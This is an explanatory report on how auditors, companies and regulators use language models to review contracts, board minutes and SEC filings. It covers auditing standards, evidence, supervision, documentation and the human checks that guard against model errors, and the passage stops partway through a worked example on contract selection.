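# Accuracy and human oversight when language models support audits and regulatory filing review

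## Audits, regulatory filings and where language models enter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a request. Auditors use these models to read contracts and board minutes, companies use them to draft and check the reports they must publish, and regulators use them to examine those reports. Language models make mistakes, and a single wrong figure can mislead an investor. Whether an answer is good enough depends on how it will be used and who checks it first.

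### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which are the income statement, the balance sheet, the statement of cash flows and the explanatory notes. Shareholders and creditors read these statements but cannot inspect the company's books, so they rely on an auditor. The auditor is an independent accountant who tests the statements and takes responsibility for a published opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Managers remain responsible for the statements themselves.

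The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets them in the United Kingdom. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". The PCAOB does not express it as a percentage. The auditor must reduce audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated statements, to an appropriately low level. Auditors can therefore use a tool that makes some errors, but the standard does not specify how many are acceptable.

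The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require, whether in amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. Listing a loan due next month among long-term debts is a misstatement, and so is omitting a required note about a lawsuit. The standard separates factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt, from judgmental ones, where the auditor finds management's estimate or choice of accounting policy unreasonable. The distinction also applies to testing a language model, because a tester can mark its answer about an invoice total right or wrong, but two competent accountants may disagree about the proper value of a doubtful debt.

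The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users make based on the financial statements. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2810* uses the Supreme Court's test of whether a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Auditors usually start from a percentage. The FRC's example is five percent of profit before tax for a manufacturer, or one percent of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but auditors may go higher or lower. A fairly small error may still matter to readers because of its nature, for example if it concerns directors' pay or a transaction with a related party.

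Suppose a manufacturer earns £20 million before tax and its auditor sets materiality at £1 million. An auditor who looked only for single errors above £1 million could miss three errors of £400,000 each, which total £1.2 million if they all push profit the same way. The auditor therefore plans the work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, of perhaps £700,000. The FRC prescribes no formula for the gap, so the auditor sets it by judgment, based partly on errors found in earlier audits. Misstatements below a third, much lower threshold are "clearly trivial", and the auditor need not list them.

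To reach an opinion, the auditor gathers audit evidence, which the PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines as all the information behind the auditor's conclusions, including information that contradicts management. The auditor judges evidence by its quantity and its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. For example, a letter from a bank is generally more reliable than the company's own record of its balance. Gathering more evidence of the same poor quality does not make up for that quality, which matters for language models because they produce large volumes of output so easily. An auditor who once read 40 contracts can now have a model read all 4,000. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) points out that results covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing would be.

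### The Form 10-K and its review

A regulatory filing is a document that a law or regulator requires an organisation to submit. Most US public companies must file Form 10-K every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets. The form covers topics in a fixed order. According to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, they include the company's business, the main risks, legal proceedings, management's discussion of the year's results, and the audited financial statements with the auditor's report. Companies also file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters.

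The company prepares the 10-K. Its chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate and complete, and a majority of the current directors must sign it (SEC, 2017). The auditor's opinion is on the financial statements, which are only part of the document. Much of the rest, including the risk factors and management's discussion, is the company's own account.

Software can read part of a 10-K without interpreting prose. XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language, attaches a tag to each reported figure, so a program can identify a number as revenue for a given year without guessing from its position on the page. The SEC adopted a rule requiring XBRL for financial statements in 2009. In 2018 it began moving to Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read. A reader can click on a tagged figure to see its definition, its period and the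 relevant accounting guidance, as the SEC's *Inline XBRL* page describes. The tags apply to the cover page, the financial statements with their footnotes, and certain other disclosures.

Tags also help language models. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites studies in which models made fewer errors with structured data than with ordinary web pages or unstructured text. But companies tag their own filings, and a program that relies on a wrong tag will retrieve the wrong number.

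The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes how the regulator reviews filings after companies submit them. Staff must give every reporting company some level of review at least once every three years, and they review many companies more often, using criteria that the SEC does not disclose. They may review the whole filing, only the financial statements and related disclosure, or only one or more specific items. If they think the company could significantly improve its compliance, they send comments, which can ask it to explain something, amend the filing, or change its disclosure in a future filing. The company answers each comment by letter, and the staff may write again. The SEC publishes the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Many reviews end without comments. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports an average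 review length of about 48 days over the review years 2019 to 2023.

The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of any 10-K. The company and the others who prepared the disclosure remain responsible for it.

### The company, the auditor and the regulator

The same mistake by a language model does different damage depending on who is using the model. For example, a model might overlook a contract clause that requires a company to pay a large penalty if it closes a factory, in a year when the company has decided to close one.

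If the company's finance team uses the model to prepare its 10-K, the accounts may omit the liability. Investors then read an incomplete filing that two senior officers have certified. The company has the best chance of catching the error, though, because its staff know about the factory and hold every document.

If the auditor's model overlooks the clause, the audit fails to catch the company's existing error. Readers then trust the statements more than they should because an independent auditor has given an opinion on them. A false alarm is less serious for the auditor, since someone only has to read the contract and perhaps ask the client a question. But enough false alarms will use up the time the tool was meant to save.

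The regulator usually works from the filing and its exhibits, and can ask for more. If its model misses a problem, the problem stays on the public record without a comment, though the company is still responsible for it. For a regulator, a false alarm may be more awkward than a miss, because if staff pass it on without checking, the company has to answer a baseless question, and both the staff's letter and the reply later become public.

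### Language models, retrieval and agentic systems

Developers build a language model by training a program on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. The user gives it a prompt, which contains an instruction and any material it needs, and the program generates a response piece by piece. It can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The FRC describes the process as reproducing statistical patterns "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic". People dispute that description, but auditors face the same practical difficulty either way, because a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one.

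The FRC lists five faults in the output of these models. For example, a sales contract might let the customer return goods within 90 days if they arrive late. A model summarising it might invent a discount (a hallucination), leave out the right of return (an omission), or describe that right as unconditional (a distortion). It might also argue from the clause that no sale took place (faulty reasoning), or give the period as 90 days in one paragraph and 60 in another (an inconsistency). An omission is often the hardest to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer has to go back to the contract to find it.

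A model's training data will not have included a client's unpublished contracts, but retrieval-augmented generation can give the model access to them. The system splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, it finds passages that seem relevant and places them in the context window, and the model answers from those. If each passage has a fixed identifier, the answer can cite its source and a reviewer can check it against the original. Retrieval can also introduce errors. If the search returns the original contract but not the amendment that changed the price, the model may report the old price, as the original contract states it.

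In the simplest arrangement, a person writes one prompt and reviews the answer. An agentic system carries out several steps toward a goal, with some freedom to choose those steps. For example, it might look for revenue contracts that deserve testing by choosing which files to open, extracting terms from them, looking up an accounting rule, checking its first result and trying again. The FRC calls a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system while it is in use a "human in the loop". That person can check every answer when using single prompts, but typically oversees an agentic system at control points, which are defined moments when the system stops for review or permission. Between control points, a small early error can grow as later steps build on it.

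Designers choose how much freedom to give a model. In one of the FRC's illustrative examples, a model extracts and evaluates risk indicators in each contract, such as refund terms or contingent payments. An ordinary calculation then turns the results into a score, and the auditor tests every contract above a set threshold. People designed the whole sequence in advance, and the tool's main freedom is to refer uncertain cases to a person. Under the PCAOB's rules, when an auditor picks items for a particular characteristic, as in this example, instead of drawing a representative sample, the results cannot be projected onto the items left out. This limit applies whether or not AI is used.

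### Typical tasks

Most uses in audits and filings are versions of a few tasks:

- From a year of board minutes, a model writes a summary that points the auditor to matters such as a dispute or a planned acquisition.
- It extracts specified terms from contracts, for example renewal dates, refund rights or signs that the contract contains a lease.
- Given a sample of recorded transactions, it matches each one to its invoice and reports differences in amount, date or party.
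- It checks that the financial statements agree with themselves, so that a total in the balance sheet equals the same total in the notes.
- For a company preparing a filing, it drafts a disclosure from internal records and last year's text.
- It answers questions about a finished filing, such as how much debt falls due next year, and gives the page.

Some of these uses are recent. The audit firms that PCAOB staff spoke to for the *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and some barred it from audit procedures. Summarising legal documents and comparing amounts in the financial statements with audited figures were still only possible future uses. Companies mentioned first drafts of internal documents and help with account reconciliations. By March 2026, the FRC was listing summarising minutes, checking the accuracy of financial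 statements, categorising contracts and matching documents to samples among current uses of AI in audits, as Gavin Hinks reported in Board Agenda.

### Counting a tool's errors

An accuracy figure of 90 percent is not very informative for a tool that looks for rare problems. Suppose an auditor has 100 contracts, 10 of which contain a refund clause that affects revenue, and a tool flags the contracts it classifies as having one.

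| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract has the clause | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Contract does not | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real problems the tool finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or about 47%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. The tool classifies 89 of the 100 contracts correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly but find no refund clauses.

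Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If the same tool reviews 1,000 contracts, again with 10 refund clauses among them, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it still finds 8 of the clauses. But it now raises 99 false alarms among the 990 clean contracts, so precision falls to about 7%. A vendor's precision figure from a test set full of problem contracts can therefore be far higher than the precision an auditor will get on a real client's contracts.

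The rates are calculated from the number of documents, regardless of their monetary value. Recall is 80% whether the two contracts the tool missed are worth £500 in total or £5 million, but only the larger sum would exceed an auditor's materiality threshold of £1 million.

Summaries and drafts contain no flags to count, so a tester needs something else to count. For a summary of minutes, someone who knows the minutes can list in advance the matters that a good summary must mention. Recall is then the share of those matters that the summary includes, and precision is the share of the summary's statements that the minutes support.

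## What auditing standards and filing rules require of AI-assisted work

No auditing standard sets the recall or precision that a tool must reach. The standards govern auditors' work and mostly don't cover their software, so an auditor who uses a language model to read contracts has the same duties as one who reads them unaided. Outside the United States, many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and the FRC issues UK versions of them. Company officers, like auditors, have the same responsibility for a filing however their staff prepared it.

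### When an AI output counts as evidence

The PCAOB's definition of audit evidence is broad enough to include a language model's output, but that does not make the output good evidence. Suppose a model extracts the delivery dates from 600 sales contracts into a table so that an auditor can check whether the company recorded the revenue in the right year. Under AS 1105, original documents are generally more reliable than versions that someone has converted into electronic form, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. The standard does not mention language models, but extraction by a model raises the same problem. The auditor needs some basis for believing that the dates in the table match the contracts, such as a comparison of sampled rows with the originals or the firm's earlier tests of the tool.

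How much reason the auditor needs to trust the table depends on how it is used. If it only helps the auditor choose which contracts to read, the evidence comes from a person reading those contracts. If the auditor relies on the table to conclude that revenue is in the right year, every extraction error directly affects that conclusion. An auditor may use one procedure for both purposes, but must then achieve the objective of each. If a run was good enough to pick out risky contracts, covering all 600 contracts does not by itself make it a test of revenue.

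AS 1105 allows auditors to test every item in an account, which it calls "100 percent examination", and lists an effectively automated procedure as one example of when they might do so. The percentage refers only to how many items the auditor examines and doesn't measure the tool's accuracy.

Two runs of a model may give different delivery dates for the same contract, or the model's date may conflict with a shipping record. When sources of evidence are inconsistent, or the auditor doubts the reliability of information, AS 1105 requires the auditor to perform further procedures to resolve the matter and to consider what else in the audit it affects.

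The company may also have used a model to prepare information it gives the auditor. Auditors who use information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and must judge whether it is precise enough for the purpose. In 2024 the PCAOB added a requirement for electronic information that the company received from outside and then passed on. For example, a customer might email a purchase order, which the company's model turns into a spreadsheet row that the auditor later receives. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over receiving and processing it.

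That requirement is part of a set of amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyze electronic information. The amendments also put more emphasis on controls over information technology and on whether data are detailed enough to be relevant (Federal Register, 2024). They do not require auditors to use any technology. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first affect the 2026 audit.

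Generative AI also makes it easier to forge documents. South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Audit Risks Mitigation Update* that these tools can produce more convincing false evidence and fabricated working papers. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must change or add to their planned procedures if conditions suggest that a document is not authentic or that someone has altered its terms without telling them.

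ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to consider the relevance and reliability of the information they use, obtain evidence about the accuracy and completeness of company data where necessary, and follow up inconsistencies. The IAASB proposed a revision in October 2022, partly because of changes in technology, and later combined that work with a wider project on how auditors respond to risk.

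### Who supervises the work and who answers for it

Every audit has an engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for it. The PCAOB's *AS 1201* makes this partner responsible for supervising the engagement team. Other team members can help supervise, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. The team consists of people, so a language model is not a member. In practice, the partner supervises the person who ran the model, and that person's work includes whatever the model contributed.

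Under AS 1201, a reviewer must evaluate whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. These tests are hard to apply to AI-assisted work because the output does not show what the model omitted. For example, to judge whether a model's summary of board minutes achieved its objective, the reviewer needs the minutes or a record that someone competent compared the summary with them.

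The amount of supervision depends on the company, the task, the risk of material misstatement, and the team member's knowledge and skill. A trainee using a new tool on complicated revenue contracts needs closer supervision than an experienced auditor using a familiar tool to match routine invoices. The partner must also personally review enough of the documentation, rather than rely on a dashboard showing that the tool completed its run, to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports the audit report.

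The international equivalent is ISA 220 (Revised), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. It gives the engagement partner overall responsibility for audit quality, including for determining that the team has appropriate resources, which include technology. Its guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgment. Under the same guidance, a firm may prohibit software it has not approved.

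"The human auditor is always accountable", according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced its guidance on generative and agentic tools. The firm and the Responsible Individual, the UK term for the person who signs the audit report on the firm's behalf, are accountable to the regulator for undetected errors. A firm may have a contractual claim against its software supplier, but that claim is no defence to a finding that the audit lacked evidence.

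A wrong answer from a model does not by itself mean the auditor breached the standards. An audit provides only reasonable assurance, so it can follow the standards and still miss something. An inspector will ask whether the auditor had good reason to rely on the output, given the risk and what the team knew about the tool at the time.

### The firm's responsibility for its tools

An engagement team usually cannot test a language model from scratch, so much of the work falls to the firm. In the United States, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* will be the governing standard from 15 December 2026, after a year's delay. When the PCAOB postponed the standard, it confirmed that firms remain under interim quality control standards until then.

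QC 1000 makes the firm's highest-ranking executive ultimately accountable for the quality control system. Each year the firm must identify what could go wrong in its audits and design responses that reduce the risk to an appropriately low level. Several provisions bear directly on AI tools:

- The firm needs policies to ensure that its technology is reliable and secure enough for audits to comply with the standards.
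- People on an engagement must be competent in using that technology, including when they obtain and evaluate evidence with it.
- If a tool comes from an outside provider, the firm must understand how the provider develops and maintains it, and must adapt or supplement it where necessary.
- The firm must watch for changes that call for a new response between its annual assessments.

The last two could be difficult for a firm that rents access to a commercial model. The supplier may replace the model without changing the product name, and the firm's test results would then describe a system its auditors no longer use. The standard does not prescribe a test for this case. A firm could meet its duty by contractually requiring the supplier to give notice of model changes and repeating its tests after each notice.

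In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments to QC 1000 that removed the requirement for large firms to have an outside person evaluate their quality control judgments and allowed firms to divide certain roles among several people. Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reported that the vote was unanimous and followed complaints about cost and workability. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. None of the amendments the PCAOB listed concerns the provisions on technology, but one affects how widely a firm must look for problems caused by a faulty tool. When a firm finds a deficiency in one audit, the requirement to consider whether other audits share it now applies only if the deficiency resulted, or could result, in insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A model that systematically overlooks contract amendments could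 easily meet that condition, and the firm would then have to look at every engagement that might have the same problem.

Outside the United States, firms follow the IAASB's ISQM 1, or ISQM (UK) 1 in Britain, which took effect in December 2022. It also covers technology that a firm develops or buys. Its guidance suggests considering whether the inputs are complete and appropriate, whether the application works as designed, and whether the outputs suit the firm's intended purpose. The firm's chief executive or managing partner has ultimate responsibility.

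### The audit file and the central record

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires an audit file to enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what it found and what it concluded. The file must also identify who performed and reviewed the work, with dates. ISA 230, the international documentation standard, uses a similar test. Neither standard mentions prompts or model versions, but an experienced auditor could hardly understand an AI-assisted procedure without knowing the model's inputs and instructions.

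Not all of this has to be in each client's audit file. In June 2025 the FRC published *AI in audit*, documentation guidance that it developed with a working group of technical experts from the audit profession. According to XBRL International's *Auditing with AI?* (2025), the guidance covers both the firm's central records under ISQM (UK) 1 and notes specific to an audit file under ISA (UK) 230. The guidance's illustrative example is a tool that tests journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledgers, to help auditors find unusual ones that may point to fraud.

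The more bespoke a tool is, the more documentation the audit file needs, according to a summary of the principle by DataSnipper, which sells audit software. If a firm gives all its teams the same tool, it can keep the design and test records centrally. The audit file then needs only the details specific to that engagement, especially how the output informed the team's judgments. A team that builds its own tool for one client has no central record to refer to, so it must put much more in the file.

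AS 1215 similarly allows firms to keep records on matters such as training and independence in a central repository if the audit file refers to it, but records on matters specific to an engagement belong in that engagement's file. These rules suggest the following split for a model that reads contracts.

| Record | Why an inspector would need it | Where it would normally go |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for this use, test results and known weaknesses | To see what grounds the firm had for relying on the tool | Central record, with a reference in the audit file |
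| Tool, model version and date of the run | To connect the output with the version the firm tested | Audit file |
| Prompt and settings | To see what the model had to look for | Central record if standard; audit file if the team wrote or changed them |
| Documents supplied, including any that failed to load | To establish what the procedure covered | Audit file |
| Output the auditor relied on, with its citations | To trace a conclusion back to the contract | Audit file |
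| Items the reviewer compared with the source, errors found and how the team resolved them | To see that the review happened and what it achieved | Audit file, with names and dates |

AS 1215 also requires abstracts or copies of contracts that matter to the audit. A model's paraphrase of a clause is a doubtful substitute, since the inspector may want to check it against the original. The file must identify the items the auditor inspected, but it can do so by describing their source and the selection rule, such as all contracts above a given value.

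An inspector cannot count on reproducing a model's output by running the prompt again. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and suppliers withdraw old versions, whereas US auditors must keep their files for seven years. The saved output is therefore the dependable record. The September amendments to QC 1000 cut the retention period for quality control documentation from seven years to five, so a firm that files a tool's test results only as quality control records could discard them while audit files still refer to them. It would be safer to keep the test results for as long as any audit file that depends on them.

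Keeping every exchange with a model would make the important ones hard to find. ISA 230 does not require auditors to keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, which seem to include five failed attempts at wording a prompt. However, AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information about a significant finding that conflicts with their final conclusion. This applies if an early prompt turned up a side letter giving a major customer the right to return its goods and the final prompt did not. The file should also show how the team resolved the conflict.

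The auditor must finish the necessary procedures and reviews before releasing the audit report. PCAOB rules then allow 14 days to assemble the final file, while the international standards ordinarily allow 60. After the file is due, a US auditor may add to it, giving a name, a date and a reason, but may not delete anything. An oral explanation alone is not enough to show that the team did the work, so an auditor who remembers checking 40 of the model's answers but recorded none of them would have difficulty proving it.

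### What companies and their officers must certify

US SEC rules implementing section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly report and the annual 10-K. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact or misleading omission. They also state that the financial information fairly presents the company's position. Section 906 of the Act adds criminal penalties for officers who knowingly certify a report that does not comply.

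The words "to their knowledge" give some protection to an officer whose staff relied on a faulty model, since an officer who did not know of an error has not knowingly made a false statement. But the officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to them in time, and that they have evaluated whether these controls work. If a model drafted the note on the company's debts and nobody compared it with the loan agreements, the officers have little basis for that part of the certification.

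Internal control over financial reporting is the company's own process for providing reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Under section 404 of the Act, management must assess each year whether this control is effective, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on it. A material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, whether or not a misstatement has occurred. A company that uses a model to calculate lease liabilities without an effective check could therefore have a material weakness even in a year when every figure was correct.

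Suppose a company uses a model to extract the terms of 300 leases, and a spreadsheet calculates the liability from those terms. As a control, an accountant might compare the terms of the largest leases and a sample of the rest with the signed documents, investigate differences, and sign a record of the comparison. That control helps management support its assessment of internal control, and the auditor can test it when deciding whether to use the company's lease data. Companies report material changes in internal control every quarter, so if the model replaces a manual review, management must also consider whether that change is material.

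None of these duties passes to the software supplier, just as none would pass to an outside bookkeeper. The company can delegate the work, but the officers still certify and management still assesses the controls. In the United Kingdom, the directors approve the accounts and must be satisfied that they give a true and fair view. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code also calls for the boards of the listed companies it covers to declare whether their material controls were effective, or explain why they have not.

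### Rules and guidance written for AI

The PCAOB has no auditing standard specifically for AI, but its research project on data and technology examines how auditors and companies use new tools and whether the standards need to change. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) listed research on technology-based tools among the board's plans for the rest of the year. In June the PCAOB (2026) asked for public comment on its agenda for the first time. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reported that the board received 35 letters, including letters from the four largest audit firms and the CFA Institute, and had revised the agenda by 1 October.

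The current agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still includes the research project, along with plans for staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies in financial reporting and by auditors. The PCAOB does not define the term there. AI researchers generally reserve it for systems far more capable than people, but the PCAOB probably means it to include the language models firms already use, since guidance limited to those more capable systems would have little relevance to current audits. The projects on fraud and on going concern (a company's ability to stay in business) may also address technology. None of this yet adds a binding duty specific to AI.

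South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, addressed generative AI before the FRC issued its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI. On 12 January 2023, the IRBA recommended safeguards against the risks of generative AI, including a firm policy on AI use and procedures for verifying that evidence is authentic. Acts Online's *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported a later IRBA alert on 7 October 2025, almost six months before the FRC's guidance. Canada's audit regulator had also issued an alert on AI applications in audits, reproduced in IAS Plus' *CPAB audit risk alert*. The FRC describes its guidance as "the first from any audit regulator globally", which is wrong for generative AI. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), from the main professional body for chartered accountants in England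 and Wales, also called it a world first. The FRC may still have been the first to give detailed guidance on agentic systems.

The IRBA alert helps auditors apply the existing ISAs and quality management standards when they use generative AI. It is non-authoritative, so it creates no new requirements. It covers only audits, although *IRBA Guidance on the Use of AI in Audits* notes that the same risks arise in other accounting work. The FRC's documents have a similar status. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the March guidance explains how existing requirements apply and creates no new auditing standards.

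The joint committee of the UK accountancy bodies, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), issued a draft ethics statement on AI in June 2026. Unlike auditing standards, ethics rules also apply to qualified accountants who work in companies and prepare filings. The draft is not binding, but the international ethics code for accountants already requires an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose.

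Other bodies are at earlier stages or have published only general advice. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), from Australia's standard-setter, sets out considerations for auditors and also covers clients that use AI to produce information for their reports. In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs' Auditing Standards Board, which sets standards for audits of private companies, is considering whether generative and agentic AI call for guidance, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*. The international forum of audit regulators published a report on technology in May 2026 that describes a human-led approach as essential, according to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026).

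### The argument over numerical thresholds

AS 1105, AS 1201, AS 1215, QC 1000, ISA 500, ISA 220, ISA 230 and ISQM 1 set no minimum accuracy for a tool. The FRC's March guidance leaves the nature and extent of safeguards to professional judgment. The IRBA's alert and the CCAB's draft could not impose a binding figure. The PCAOB staff is considering guidance on the threshold for clearly trivial misstatements, but this is a sum of money, not an accuracy rate. A firm that wants an accuracy target has to derive its own from the task and the risk.

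Audit firms have generally wanted flexible standards. In its *PCAOB Comment Letter* on the proposal for technology-assisted analysis, the audit firm RSM argued that "principles-based and nimble" standards suit firms and clients of every size. RSM welcomed the lack of any requirement to use the technology, but objected that the proposed testing of controls over external electronic information was too prescriptive.

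The pace of rule-making supports this view. The PCAOB adopted the technology amendments in June 2024, and they first apply to fiscal years that began 18 months later. A minimum accuracy rate chosen in 2024 would have rested on tests of models that firms have since replaced. It would also have had to vary by task, because errors that are acceptable in a tool that suggests contracts for an auditor to read would be unacceptable in a tool whose output goes into a conclusion without anyone reading it. A single percentage could do harm if firms took it as permission to stop checking a tool once it had passed.

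One objection to flexible standards is that they leave the real decision to inspectors. A firm might judge that a tool that finds 95% of unusual contract terms is good enough when combined with a sample check, then learn two years later that an inspector disagrees. The inspector's view then works as a rule, though nobody proposed it or invited comment on it. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2024) raised this concern about QC 1000, warning of "second-guessing through inspections and enforcement". She complained that the PCAOB would suggest certain steps were sufficient and then add a "however" that removed the certainty. Her criticism was about quality control in general, but it applies with some force to AI, where firms have few past inspection findings to guide them. It may soon matter more, since the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to focus more on firms' quality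 control systems, which include the approval of tools.

Guidance published before problems appear partly answers the objection. The FRC said its March 2026 guidance codified good practice and was not a response to deficiencies it had found. Firms have asked for more such guidance. ICAEW's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (2025) welcomed the June 2025 document as a first step but called for further clarity. In the United States, the PCAOB introduced a process in June 2026 to resolve firms' questions about interpreting its standards, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Regulators could go further without fixing a universal number by publishing anonymised cases that give the task, the tool's measured error rates, the human checks and the inspector's verdict. Firms could then compare their own tools with these cases before an inspection.

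## Deciding how far an AI answer will be relied on

Since no standard sets an accuracy figure, a firm has to start by asking what harm would result if an answer were wrong and nobody noticed. It can do this before choosing a model or writing a prompt. A wrong delivery date does little harm if it only changes which contracts an auditor reads first, but far more if the auditor relies on it for a conclusion about revenue.

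A firm can't judge how much review it needs until it knows what would happen if an error went unnoticed, even if it expects a reviewer to notice errors.

### Three kinds of risk

In its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, the FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three categories: a tool may produce deficient output, an auditor may misuse sound output, or the firm's method may fail to meet auditing standards even though the tool works and the auditors follow their instructions. The guidance does not cover cybersecurity, cost or the gradual loss of staff expertise.

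Each of the five output faults can lead an auditor into a different mistake:

| Fault | Example | What follows if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A model cites a board resolution approving a large payment, but no such resolution exists | The auditor treats an unauthorised payment as approved |
| Omission | A summary of a loan agreement leaves out the bank's right to demand early repayment if profits fall | The auditor does not test whether the loan has become a short-term debt |
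| Distortion | The directors discussed selling a subsidiary, and the summary says they agreed to sell it | The auditor expects the accounts to treat the subsidiary as held for sale |
| Faulty reasoning | A model concludes that a customer will pay because it paid last year, although it has since become insolvent | The auditor accepts a debt at full value that the company should have written down |
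| Inconsistency | A model classifies two leases with identical terms differently | The auditor accepts a lease liability that omits one of them |

The FRC traces these faults to limits in the models, such as training data that may be out of date. People can also cause deficient outputs. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess each of a company's controls and combine the results, but does not ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall verdict may then be too favourable even if every individual assessment is right. In another, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and outdated facts in it lead the tool to neglect matters that are now important.

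An auditor can misuse an accurate output. For example, a tool might check whether contracts contain leases and summarise the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations, such as a duty to restore a site, that require the company to record a liability. An auditor might also treat a tool's risk rating as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgment.

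The FRC allows an AI-enabled procedure to be less persuasive than the one it replaces, provided the firm does not overstate how persuasive it is and the audit as a whole still meets the standards. A firm's method fails the standards if, for example, it lets teams drop their usual tests of revenue merely because a model now reads every contract. An engagement team is very unlikely to detect this kind of failure, because it comes from following the firm's own instructions.

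### How much confidence is enough

The guidance's central principle is that the confidence a firm needs in an output depends on how auditors will use it. A firm can gain that confidence through the tool's design, certification (its internal process for approving a tool for a stated use), staff training and rules, and human review. These can partly substitute for one another. Reviewers may be able to check less if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. They may need to check more if auditors write their own prompts, because central tests are then a weaker guide to what the tool will do.

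Extra review cannot always make up for a less accurate tool. Checking a summary's citations, for example, will not reveal a clause that the summary left out, so it cannot compensate for a tool that often omits things. One reason the FRC gives for a firm to control more tightly when and how its staff use a tool is that reviewers may not reliably spot the tool's errors.

### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

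One of the guidance's two worked examples is a tool that summarises board minutes for an auditor who is assessing where misstatements are likely. The tool splits the minutes into numbered passages. The model summarises each meeting, looks for themes that only emerge across the whole period, and combines the results into a summary that cites the passages. Under its prompt, the model should include a matter if in doubt.

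Suppose the tool's summary omits a regulator's investigation recorded in the minutes. If nobody notices, the auditor may plan no work on a possible fine. But the hypothetical firm also requires the auditor to read the minutes, and the auditor should find the investigation there. The firm therefore approves the tool without perfect test results. It would have tolerated fewer errors if the auditor did not have to read the minutes.

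The firm also considers whether a more complex system could replace the full reading. It decides against this because it doubts that the models of early 2026 would be consistent enough and expects human reading to be a more efficient way to get the confidence it needs. A firm testing newer models might decide differently.

The auditor therefore still has to read the minutes in full. The tool directs attention to the passages that matter most and may pick up a pattern the auditor would have missed. But an auditor with a fluent summary and a deadline may only skim the minutes. The firm would then be accepting more errors than it had judged safe for a tool whose output nobody fully checks.

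### Contract selection: nobody checks each classification

The other worked example is the tool that scores contracts for risk and selects those above a threshold for testing. Some of its risk indicators, such as a refund term, are either present or absent. Others, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, require evaluation, which the model does in a separate step.

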